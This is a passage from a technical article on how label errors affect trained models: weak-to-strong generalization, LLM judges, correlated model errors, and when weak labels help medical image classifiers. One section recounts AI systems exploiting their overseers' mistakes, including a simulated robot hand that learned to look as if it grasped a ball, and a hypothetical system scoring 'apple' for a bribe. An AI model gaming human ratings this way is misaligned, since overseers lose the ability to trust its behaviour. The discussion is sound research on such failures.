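Wei and colleagues tested whether human labeling errors follow patterns within a class. They used a network's features to sort the images of each class into five groups of similar images, and compared how often each group received each wrong label. They repeated this with synthetic errors that had the same confusion matrix but depended only on an image's true class. The human errors varied much more between groups, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. That p-value overstates the certainty because it comes from ten repeats of the analysis on the same labels, and it doesn't measure how much the pattern matters to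 a student.

A naively trained network was 92.9% accurate with clean labels, 85.0% accurate with the first set of human labels, 17.2% of which were wrong, and about 91.0% accurate with synthetic errors from the same confusion matrix. If the workers' accuracy is taken as the supervisor's, the PGR was about 22% with human errors and 81% with synthetic ones. Across all five versions of the human labels, the network was between 4.35 and 9.00 points less accurate with human errors than with synthetic ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the difference was only 1.20 points.

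This may seem surprising, since most of a worker's errors were not shared. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that people mislabel misleading or ambiguous images, and that networks memorise such errors more easily than evenly scattered ones. An error that half of all workers would make is also hard to remove by averaging their labels, even though a second worker would often not repeat it.

Some of the labels counted as errors were reasonable. In CIFAR-100, the official label for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". This is counted as a predictable mistake in an audit, so it is worth looking at the examples before blaming the supervisor.

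### Language models as labellers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), language-model judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of one and with each other 76% of the time. If a judge with that self-agreement were wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items in each of two runs, it would be wrong in both runs on 13% of items, so 65% of its errors would recur. *CyclicJudge* (2026) finds that stable differences between judges account for most of the variance in benchmark scores. The random part shrinks as models become more capable, but the stable differences do not.

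In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays three times each. The most severe and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000, although their scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Averaging several grades from the same model made its score more stable but not more accurate.

The effect of a fixed severity depends on the form of the label. A severe model that grades essays pass or fail will fail many borderline essays, and a student can learn to do the same. If the model only picks the better of two essays, its severity applies to both and cancels out.

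In Zhu's experiment, errors were concentrated on particular items. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten points and decided whether each answer included each point. Only 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, but nearly all the errors were in the same direction. It credited 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

Five of the 130 points on the checklists accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Each question had about 14 answers, and a little under half of the points were absent, so the judge probably accepted those five points in most of the answers that lacked them. A student trained naively on these verdicts would learn to make the same errors, even though the judge was more than 95% accurate. Zhu recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections for each point separately, which would expose such errors.

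### Errors that different models share

If two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. This limits how well a second model can replace expensive clean labels as a check on the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

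The random baseline is low because it treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen. A plausible wrong option would attract even models that have nothing else in common. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error when they agree on the right answer, and this would happen more often with more accurate models. Plausible wrong options are still a practical problem because the errors they cause can survive a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

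Goel and colleagues developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, two yes-or-no models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their final answers. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

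In Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, students gained less on tasks where they had been more similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for differences in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35. An auditor can measure similarity before training the student, but the correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the smaller gains. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that proving this would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable.

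## Language-model experiments with equal accuracy and different errors

The correlation that Goel and colleagues found doesn't prove that similar errors cause the smaller gains. Burns and colleagues had already tested this more directly in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They fixed the share of wrong labels and varied which labels were wrong. In one experiment they also kept the labels themselves the same and only made them easier for the student to predict.

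### Linear probes on science questions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a finished model's internal features as input. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts only these weights. Burns and colleagues ran SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and used its features for both supervisors and students. Each supervisor was a probe that used only the first k features, while the student used all of them. The student could therefore copy any supervisor exactly by giving the extra features a weight of zero.

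Each supervisor trained on 10,000 questions and then labelled the remaining 13,000 for the student. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor on far more test questions than the supervisor got right, a sign that it had copied mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor only when the supervisor was right. Agreement was below 100%, which the researchers attributed to the limited number of labels and a mild penalty on large weights.

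The comparison used true labels, with enough flipped at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. This student and the one trained on the supervisor's labels had the same features and equally accurate labels, so the gap in their accuracy must come from which labels were wrong.

The researchers then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping various fractions of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy.

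Suppose, for example, that the supervisor is right on 75% of balanced questions and the researchers flip a random fifth of its labels. The labels are now 65% accurate (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), and if the errors are evenly split, the information per label falls from 0.19 to 0.07 bits. A student that gets back to 75% is ten points more accurate than its labels, but it has not corrected any of the supervisor's own mistakes. Human labels probably contain a similar mixture of random slips and habitual mistakes, so a student that outperforms its human labellers may have removed only the slips.

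Burns and colleagues got a compatible result when they fine-tuned whole models. Adding random noise to a small model's labels made the students worse at reproducing those labels, especially early in training, but the students did not end up more accurate.

Linear probes don't always copy their supervisors. In another experiment, AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled 40,000 photographs. The students were probes on the features of DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. One student reached 64.2% accuracy, while the same kind of probe trained on clean labels reached 74.9%, so the PGR was 41.5%. With a smaller DINO model, the PGR was 57.8%. AlexNet's errors came from a real model rather than from random flips, but the design didn't guarantee that a DINO probe could reproduce them. The lack of progress on SciQ therefore most likely happened because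 the design made copying so easy, not because probes are poor students.

### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

The next experiment used whole language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues measured the error rate of a small model's labels, then flipped some of the true labels to make five artificial sets of labels with the same error rate.

| Set | Which labels are wrong | What a student must do to copy the errors on new examples |
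|---|---|---|
| Small model | The ones the small model gets wrong | Predict where a less capable model fails |
| Random | Arbitrary ones | Nothing it could learn would help |
| Longest prompts | The examples with the most characters | Work out the true answer and reverse it if the prompt is long |
| Shortest prompts | The examples with the fewest characters | Work out the true answer and reverse it if the prompt is short |
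| Low confidence | The ones on which the strong model, after training on clean labels, is least confident | Work out the answers to the questions it finds hardest, then reverse them |
| High confidence | The ones that the same strong model gets right most confidently | Reverse the answers it knows best |

The sets based on prompt length resemble the geometry grader more than the grader who goes by length, who never looked at the answers. In these sets, the labels are all right on one side of the cutoff and all reversed on the other, so someone who knew the cutoff could recover every true answer.

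The two sets based on confidence should also affect students differently. Errors on a model's hardest questions should behave much like random ones, because a model that can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones can barely detect which labels are reversed. Errors on its easiest questions are easy to recognise in principle, but learning them requires the model to reverse answers it already gets right.

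PGR varied widely between label sets on the same task. Random errors did well even though evenly split random errors leave the fewest bits of information in the labels, so more information cannot explain the result. The comparison with the small model's own labels is slightly less exact than the others, because the labels differ in form as well as in where the errors fall. On the language tasks, the small model's labels were probabilities, while the artificial sets started from true answers and apparently consisted of yes-or-no labels.

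Burns and colleagues also tracked how often each student agreed with its labels during training. With the small model's errors, students often improved at the task for a while and then began learning the errors. With errors on the longest prompts, they began learning the errors much sooner. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout because they learned the task without the errors. The value of labels with predictable errors therefore depends on when training stops, and the best time to stop varies with the type of error.

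Even labels with no errors can differ in value. Supervisors tend to fail on hard examples, so the researchers tested students trained on clean labels for easy examples only. They fine-tuned models on chess puzzles below a chosen difficulty rating, usually 50,000 at a time. These models did well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

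On the language tasks, the researchers rated each question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They kept the number of training questions fixed and every label correct. Including harder questions in training generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well with easy questions alone. So if most of a supervisor's mistakes are on hard questions, deleting them all would not make its remaining labels equivalent to the same number of correct labels drawn from the whole task.

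### Writing the label into the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a message to the end of every prompt. If the small model had labelled an example "incorrect", the message read "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could therefore predict every weak label by reading the message.

With naive training, the average PGR across tasks was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with around 0.2 on the original prompts. The original-prompt result is lower than that of GPT-4, which typically recovered half the performance gap with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, but it is close to the median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

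This experiment isolates imitation better than any other in the appendix, because the added message changed only how hard the weak labels were to predict. The labels had the same errors and the same confusion matrix with and without the message, so they carried the same number of bits about the truth. Labelling the examples a second time would also have given the same rate of disagreement. In principle, the message didn't make the errors depend more on the input, because the small model had already computed its labels from the text.

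The result leaves open whether the students forgot how to do the task. The message was in every prompt, including at test time, so a student that had learned to rely on it might still answer well without it. The paper reports no test with the message removed. Few supervisors write their verdict into the question, but a milder version occurs in chat, where people often say what they believe before asking for an answer and then rate the reply.

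### How often students repeat a small model's mistakes

The rate of agreement between student and supervisor gives a minimum for how many mistakes the student repeats. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy and A the share of test examples on which the two agree. Even if the student agrees with every correct answer, that accounts for only a of the agreement, and the rest must be shared mistakes. As a share of all the supervisor's mistakes, the student therefore repeats at least

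(A − a) / (1 − a)

If a supervisor is 70% accurate and a student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student repeats at least half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues report that agreement under naive training was consistently high on the language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so their students were repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes.

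At least part of this came from training on the weak labels. On the reward-model comparisons, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training examples). They had not yet seen any example twice, so they were probably learning something about the errors that carries over to new examples, rather than memorising individual labels.

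The researchers measured the damage by stopping training when the student did best against the true answers, which a developer without clean labels could not do. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward-model comparisons. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels.

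In apparent contrast, Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes, even though these students had more capacity to imitate and were trained to do so without early stopping. The trend also appeared in the loss, so it did not come from counting only final answers. They conclude that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. They cite earlier work on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), in which students also had surprising trouble matching their teachers.

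A simpler explanation could account for some of the trend. Larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so they share fewer with the supervisor whatever labels they train on. Commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an online dialogue about AI risk, argued over this. One estimated from the paper's charts that the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, and that the student agreed with about 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its mistakes. By those figures, the student was wrong on about 34% of questions, repeating the supervisor's mistake on 28% and making its own on the other 6%.

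The commenter attributed all 28 points to the weak labels. Another commenter replied that the same large model would have got some of those questions wrong even after training on clean labels, because hard questions are hard for both models. When the student and supervisor are about the same size, nearly all their shared mistakes might have happened even with clean labels. The charts don't show how often a student trained on clean labels repeats the supervisor's mistakes, which would settle the question.

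The comparison by Goel and colleagues comes close, though it used other models. Students trained on the weak supervisor's labels repeated about 28% of the supervisor's mistakes that a clean-label student avoided. On that evidence, students do imitate the supervisor's mistakes, but imitation accounts for less than the first commenter assumed.

When a student repeats a mistake, its features may still encode the right answer. Burns and colleagues also fitted linear probes with clean labels to a large model's final features. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning with clean labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the true answers easier to read from the features, though the student's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

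### The dispute over human errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, argued in 2022 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would learn when people are wrong, and he expected the result to be fatal if a powerful system also maximised those ratings.

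Burns and colleagues share part of this concern and warn that human errors may be easier to copy than the errors in their tests. They also conjecture that, of two students equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalise worse under naive training. The finding that larger students imitate less may therefore not carry over to human supervisors.

The more optimistic character in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* objects that networks tolerate large amounts of label noise. She cites the experiment by Rolnick and colleagues in which digit classifiers coped with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. She asks why biased human ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance if the same holds for future systems.

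A commenter gave the standard reply. In that experiment, the right label was always at least as common as any wrong one, and accuracy dropped to around 50% when the two were about equally common. Yudkowsky worried about cases where the label people are most likely to give is wrong. The experiment suggests that a network would learn the wrong answer in those cases.

An opponent answered that mislabelling a large share of examples, though not most of them, is also a compactly describable error and does little harm. This is correct, but it answers only a loose reading of Yudkowsky's sentence. Even a very regular error cancels out unless it affects most examples of some kind of input. The noise experiment tested only minority errors (up to an equal split), so it doesn't show how often people's errors are in the majority.

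The same opponent also cited the weak-to-strong results, in which larger students kept improving under a fixed supervisor. This was true of the language tasks, but in chess PGR fell as the student grew, and Burns and colleagues suggest that accuracy itself may have declined for the largest students.

How soon a student adopts majority errors depends on what it already knew. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the basic experiment with openly available models, describes this in Bayesian terms: the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student starts out favouring the truth.

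A rough calculation shows how many labels could cancel that head start. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 20% of balanced questions and its errors are completely predictable. A student that models the labels as true answers with 20% random errors has an average log loss of 0.722 bits per label. One that predicts the supervisor's errors exactly has a loss of zero, so each label favours imitation by 0.722 bits on average. If the student initially treats the supervisor's error pattern as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less plausible than the truth, about 1,400 labels cancel the difference. If the pattern has a short description and the difference is only 2¹⁰⁰, about 140 labels are enough.

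Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, so these counts are only illustrations, but they show why it matters whether errors are "compactly describable". A small language model's mistakes may take a great many bits to specify, while "raters prefer longer answers" takes very few, particularly for a model that has read what people write about each other. An Alignment Forum post on weak-to-strong generalization similarly concludes that, at some point, a very strong student will learn the errors of a very weak teacher.

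The head start may not always favour the truth either. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested methods for extracting a particular concept from a model on tasks where a second feature could also sort the examples. Most methods extracted whichever feature was more prominent in the model, rather than the one specified in the prompt. Performance dropped sharply on a dataset about political facts, where political leaning was the distracting feature, even though the prompt clearly stated the intended concept. These tests did not compare supervisors of equal accuracy, but they are evidence against assuming that the truth is always easiest for a pretrained model to learn.

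Part of the disagreement is about how people use a trained student, and none of these experiments tests that. In an example by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a system learns to label videos by predicting what a person would say. It might label a video "apple" because the video shows a written offer of $100 for that label. Such a video would rarely appear in a random test set, so the system's measured accuracy could be excellent. But a program that searches for the video with the highest "apple" score could find it.

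Something similar happened with a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgements of its behaviour. It learned to position itself in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The optimistic character's side replied that this system learned from scratch, while a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and needs only a small adjustment. That difference may make such failures rarer, but high accuracy on ordinary examples cannot show that it does. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether their students would remain reliable if another system optimised against them.

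### Other models and real labelling errors

EleutherAI used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as the supervisor and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student. It tried 25 datasets and set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. On the other 21, the student always did better than its supervisor. This supports the basic weak-to-strong effect outside OpenAI, though the standard runs included a loss term that rewards confident answers. Runs without the term gave broadly similar results. All the labels came from the supervisor, so the replication does not test whether a different pattern of errors would have changed the outcome.

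*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies written demonstrations and comparisons between responses, the two kinds of supervision that chat models usually receive, instead of class labels. It uses small language models to simulate unreliable versions of both. An otherwise good demonstration can contain a flawed step, so matching two supervisors on accuracy would be harder with demonstrations than on a yes-or-no task.

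*Working with Label Errors in NLP* argues that researchers have greatly overestimated how robust language models are to real labelling errors, because most studies flip labels without regard to the text, whereas human errors often depend on it. Wei and colleagues found similar results for human errors on photographs, as did Xu and colleagues for a model's errors on tissue images. The general finding that equally accurate labels can produce very different students therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's experiments.

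The more specific results have narrower support. The experiments with nested-feature probes, with labels flipped by prompt length or by confidence, and with labels in the prompt all come from one appendix, whose experiments Burns and colleagues describe as initial. The SciQ result is also limited to one dataset and one model's features. Their finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes comes from the main part of the paper, but it covers only supervisors that are language models.

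To find out whether human supervisors are different, Burns and colleagues suggest having children aged about eight or nine label examples for the strongest current models. The researchers would know the true answers, so they could count how many of the children's mistakes a student repeats and compare that number with the number for a student whose labels contain equally many random errors.

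## Deciding whether to add weak labels to clean ones

A developer may have a few clean labels and a much larger set of weak ones. Whether adding the weak labels helps can depend on the number of clean ones. In a test on medical images, Xu and colleagues found that the same 50,000 weak labels greatly improved a student with ten clean labels but made a student with 5,000 much worse. If each weak label were worth a fixed fraction of a clean one, the weak labels would have helped both students.

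The weak labels came from BiomedCLIP, the vision-language model that labelled the medical images in earlier sections. It has 400 million parameters and was trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical papers. The student was usually an image network with no medical pretraining and eight million parameters, about 50 times fewer than its supervisor. The experiments test the channel view of labels, but they are a poor guide to what a student could do in weak-to-strong training, where it is more capable than its supervisor.

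### The crossover

The lymph-node images from earlier sections come from PatchCamelyon, a dataset of 327,680 images, half of which show cancer. Xu and colleagues scored students by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a student scores a random cancerous image higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so random errors can lower a student's confidence without changing its AUC.

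| Clean labels | No weak labels | 1,000 weak labels | 5,000 weak labels | 50,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.908 | 0.876 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.937 | 0.874 |

Each figure is the average of three runs. With 50,000 weak labels, the number of clean labels hardly affected the student's AUC, which stayed close to the 0.84 of BiomedCLIP's own scores. Students trained only on clean labels passed 0.84 between 50 and 100 labels. With 100 or more clean labels, adding weak labels lowered the AUC in every case, and with 500 or more, larger sets of weak labels lowered it further.

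More labels can't reduce the information available to a student. A student that knew which labels were weak could ignore them and keep its score of 0.970. The score fell because the training method gave every label the same weight. If a developer mixes 5,000 clean labels with 50,000 weak ones, and BiomedCLIP always mislabels a certain kind of image, the wrong labels for that kind outnumber the right ones by ten to one.

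Xu and colleagues also derive a formula for the crossover. Suppose that a student's avoidable error with n clean labels is α/n^β, and that with very many weak labels it levels off at δ. The two are equal at

n = (α/δ)^(1/β)

For most networks in the PatchCamelyon tests, the exponent β was between 0.5 and 0.75. With β at 0.5, a supervisor with half the δ would stay useful until there were four times as many clean labels.

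The crossover came at different points on the other two datasets. In one, students had to sort photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, but BiomedCLIP judged only whether each lesion looked malignant. Students trained on its labels levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6, and students trained on clean labels overtook them once they had between 20 and 50. On chest X-rays, students trained on weak labels levelled off at a similar AUC, about 0.62, but students learned the 15 possible labels so slowly that the crossover came between 250 and 500 clean labels. The crossover depends on both the quality of the weak labels and how fast the student learns from clean ones.

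A larger student did not help much. Xu and colleagues tried six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters on PatchCamelyon. With at most 50 clean labels, the best AUC for each was between 0.841 and 0.865. They conclude that the labeller limits how well the student can do, but all six students were smaller than the labeller, BiomedCLIP. In the language-model experiments, where the student was the larger model, students often did better than their supervisors.

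### What the 50,000 labels were worth

At BiomedCLIP's error rate on the tissue images, 27.2%, a label with random errors carries about 0.156 bits, against one bit for a clean label, so 50,000 such labels should equal about 7,800 clean ones, as predicted earlier from λ. The table shows what the weak labels were actually worth, estimated by interpolating between the scores of students trained only on clean labels.

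| Added to 10 clean labels | AUC | Clean labels needed for the same AUC | Clean labels per weak label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 labels with random errors | 0.946 | 1,000 to 5,000, probably about 1,500 | 0.03 |
| 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP | 0.844 | 50 to 100, probably about 60 | 0.001 |

So λ was about five times too high for the random errors and more than 100 times too high for BiomedCLIP's. The estimate for random errors is rough, because small differences in AUC near the top correspond to thousands of clean labels. In the runs with 20 to 100 clean labels, that estimate ranges from about 1,100 to 2,800 clean labels.

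For BiomedCLIP's labels, even the average value per label is misleading, because the early labels were worth far more than the later ones. Adding the first 1,000 to ten clean labels raised the student's score to 0.830, about the score it reaches with 50 clean labels alone, so each was worth about 0.04 clean labels. The next 49,000 added about as much as another 15 clean labels.

Random errors also moved the crossover. With 1,000 clean labels, adding 50,000 randomly flipped ones still raised the AUC from 0.936 to 0.958, whereas adding BiomedCLIP's labels was already harmful with 100 clean labels. At the same error rate, adding weak labels can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether their errors are random.

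Keeping only the half of the weak labels about which BiomedCLIP was most confident lowered the scores of students with 20 or fewer clean labels by 0.005 to 0.007, because they needed more labels. Students with 50 or more clean labels scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher with this filter, but past the crossover the weak labels still hurt them.

### The decision rule

Xu and colleagues derive a rule from the crossover. The developer trains one student only on the clean labels and another on as many weak labels as possible plus very few clean ones, then compares their AUC on held-out clean labels. If the student trained with weak labels scores higher, the developer should add the weak labels. If not, the developer should leave them out and spend any remaining money on clean labels.

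The comparison has to use AUC for both the weak supervisor and the clean-label student. BiomedCLIP's accuracy on the tissue images was 72.8%. A developer who compared this with the student's AUC of 0.832 at 50 clean labels would have rejected weak labels that still helped a little.

The rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 combinations of dataset, student, labeller and numbers of labels. The three mistakes occurred with 10 or 20 clean labels and involved effects of at most 0.017. The rule was right in all 30 combinations where the effect was statistically significant.

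Most of these predictions were easy. For a given dataset, student and labeller, the rule's recommendation depends only on the number of clean labels, so the 42 cells contain only 24 separate decisions, many of them far from the crossover. When the rule predicts the result of the same student that set the weak-label ceiling, the predicted gain is the observed gain, so the rule can't be wrong.

The PatchCamelyon results offer a further check, because none of the 42 cells came from that dataset. With 0.846 as the ceiling, the rule is right in 20 of the 21 combinations that Xu and colleagues tested. The exception is a loss of 0.002.

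The rule did less well when Xu and colleagues reworded the prompts BiomedCLIP used to label skin lesions. With 100 clean labels, the rule favoured adding the weak labels from all four wordings, but adding those from the shortest wording lowered the AUC by 0.054.

Adding weak labels produced with the standard prompt wording raised the AUC by 0.053 in this test but lowered it by 0.051 in the main experiment, although both used 100 clean labels and 5,000 weak ones. The student trained only on clean labels scored 0.656 in the main experiment, but the figures for the prompt test imply a score of only about 0.531. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A developer who trains the clean-label student badly will overestimate how useful the weak labels are.

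The rule is also least reliable when developers have few clean labels, which is when they need it most. With 10 or 20 clean labels, the measured AUC on skin lesions varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.035 to 0.055, which is larger than most of the gains from adding weak labels. A more cautious version of the rule recommends weak labels only if the confidence intervals for the two students don't overlap. It recommended them in 11 of the 42 cells and was correct each time, but only two of those 11 were among the 27 skin-lesion cells.

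### Why random errors did worse on chest X-rays

On chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP's labels gave an AUC 0.027 to 0.044 higher than labels with random errors did. Random flips remove most of the information from labels for rare conditions. The table shows how random flips at BiomedCLIP's overall error rate, 28.3%, affect the labels in a sample of 5,000 X-rays.

| Label | Share of X-rays | Bits per flipped label | Correct positives left | False positives added |
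|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 53.8% | 0.140 | 1,929 | 654 |
| Infiltration | 17.7% | 0.083 | 635 | 1,165 |
| Hernia | 0.2% | 0.001 | 7 | 1,412 |

A student can't learn to recognise a hernia from seven correct examples among more than 1,400 false ones. With enough X-rays the random errors would cancel out, but 5,000 is far too few.

BiomedCLIP's labels can't help a student tell conditions apart, because each X-ray gets a single rating of normal or abnormal, copied to all 15 labels. But the student can learn what "abnormal" looks like from a few thousand examples, and an abnormal X-ray is more likely to show almost any given condition. With 100 clean labels, the student's AUC for fluid in the lungs (edema) was 0.799 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.592 with random flips. The predictable pattern in BiomedCLIP's labels was useful, even though it tightly limited how much the student could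 learn.

A fairer comparison with random errors would match each label's confusion matrix separately, as Wei and colleagues did with human labels of photographs.

Randomly flipped labels also did harm here. Adding 5,000 of them to 1,000 clean labels lowered the average AUC from 0.673 to 0.600. In Xu and colleagues' model for independent errors, such labels never hurt, but there each one counts for only a fraction of a clean label, whereas the training here gave them all full weight. If a condition affects 2% of patients, 500 clean labels include ten positives, all correct. After a developer adds 5,000 flipped labels, only about 82 of the nearly 1,470 positives are correct.

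The average across labels also hides large differences. For pneumonia, weak labels still helped when added to 5,000 clean ones, the most that Xu and colleagues tried. For "No Finding", where copying the verdict had reversed the labels, they did harm even when added to 50, the fewest tried. With 50 clean labels, AUC averaged over all the labels rose by 0.091, so a developer who applied the rule only to the average would have made the student worse at recognising healthy patients, who make up more than half of the dataset. Applying the rule separately to each label would avoid this, though reversing the "No Finding" labels would be better still.

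### Fitted exchange rates above one

Xu and colleagues also estimated λ by fitting their full formula for the student's error to the scores, and got 0.61 on chest X-rays. If λ is a share of a clean label's information, it can't exceed 1, so the two rates for skin lesions mentioned earlier, 1.46 and 3.84, are impossible.

The data probably can't determine λ. In the formula, λ affects only the part of the error that shrinks as labels accumulate, and the smallest set of weak labels had 1,000. If that part has almost vanished at that size, an exchange rate of 0.5 fits about as well as one of 4. The formula also has seven parameters, and the skin-lesion results for each student are only 15 average scores.

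Another reason to doubt the fit that produced 3.84 is that its exponent β reached 4.00, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. At that value, doubling the clean labels would divide this part of the error by 16, whereas at the exponents found on PatchCamelyon, doubling them would cut it by less than half. The fitted rates are therefore weak evidence about what a label is worth, and the direct comparison with students trained on clean labels is safer.

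### Crossovers in text tasks

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined methods said to train text classifiers using only labels from hand-written rules, such as keyword matches. The methods relied on clean labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without clean labels, they did no better than the rules themselves. Training a model directly on the clean labels beat the specialised methods in almost all cases, and on most of the classification tasks 10 to 20 clean labels per class were enough.

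Xu and colleagues also used held-out clean labels to decide when to stop training. Unless the stated totals include those labels, the student with "ten clean labels" depended on more than ten.

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied that the usual test datasets are too easy. They compared training on clean labels alone with the better of two alternatives, training on weak labels alone or training on weak labels and then clean ones. On four of six older datasets, training on clean labels alone needed fewer than 200 labels to catch up. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and product reviews into 31 categories, it needed more than 1,000. On a third, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, 200 clean labels were not enough.

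The two results are closer than the papers' titles suggest, because a thousand labels spread over 77 classes is only about 13 per class, near the range Zhu and colleagues found. A task with more classes needs more clean labels in total, so weak labels remain useful alongside a larger clean set.

These comparisons treat weak labels as almost free. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget when a weak label costs a tenth as much as a clean one. Their supervisor was a language model with half a billion parameters and their student had eight billion, so this was actual weak-to-strong training. The student trained on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. The table gives the best mix at each budget, averaged over three yes-or-no tasks.

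| Budget, in clean labels | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Approximate share of money spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

If a weak label were always worth the same fraction of a clean one, the best plan at every budget would be to buy only weak labels (if that fraction were more than a tenth) or only clean ones (if it were less). The best plan instead changes with the budget, which suggests that weak labels lose value as they accumulate, as BiomedCLIP's did.

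Stronger students may reach the crossover sooner. On a broad set of exam questions, Mallen and Belrose found that 256 clean examples brought out most of the knowledge in a model with 70 billion parameters, while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for the one with eight billion. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so weak labels could add little. Mallen and Belrose treat this result as weak evidence because the service may differ from their own training in other ways.

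### Using clean labels to correct the weak ones

Past the crossover, mixed training fails because the weak and clean labels give the student conflicting targets. In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) trained one network on the weak labels and froze it. They then trained a second model on only the clean labels, giving it both the image and the first network's features as input. The second model was never trained to reproduce a weak label, and it could learn when to rely on the first network and when to override it.

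With the grader who reverses geometry marks, the first network would learn to predict the marks, and the second would need only enough clean labels to learn that the geometry marks are backwards. With the grader who marks by length, the first network would contribute little except the length of each answer, so the second would have to learn most of the task from clean labels.

Robinson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with two sets of weak labels. One came from a network they had trained to 90% accuracy, so its errors depended on the photograph. They made the other by keeping each true label with 90% probability and otherwise drawing one of the ten labels at random, which leaves about 91% correct. They measured how fast the error fell as the number of clean labels n increased by fitting a curve proportional to 1/n^γ, where a larger γ means faster learning.

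| Errors in the weak labels | γ without weak labels | γ with weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent on the photograph | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Doubling the clean labels roughly halves the error when the exponent is 0.97, but removes only about 27% of it when the exponent is 0.46. Robinson and colleagues also quadrupled the weak labels each time they doubled the clean ones, so the improvement isn't due to the clean labels alone.

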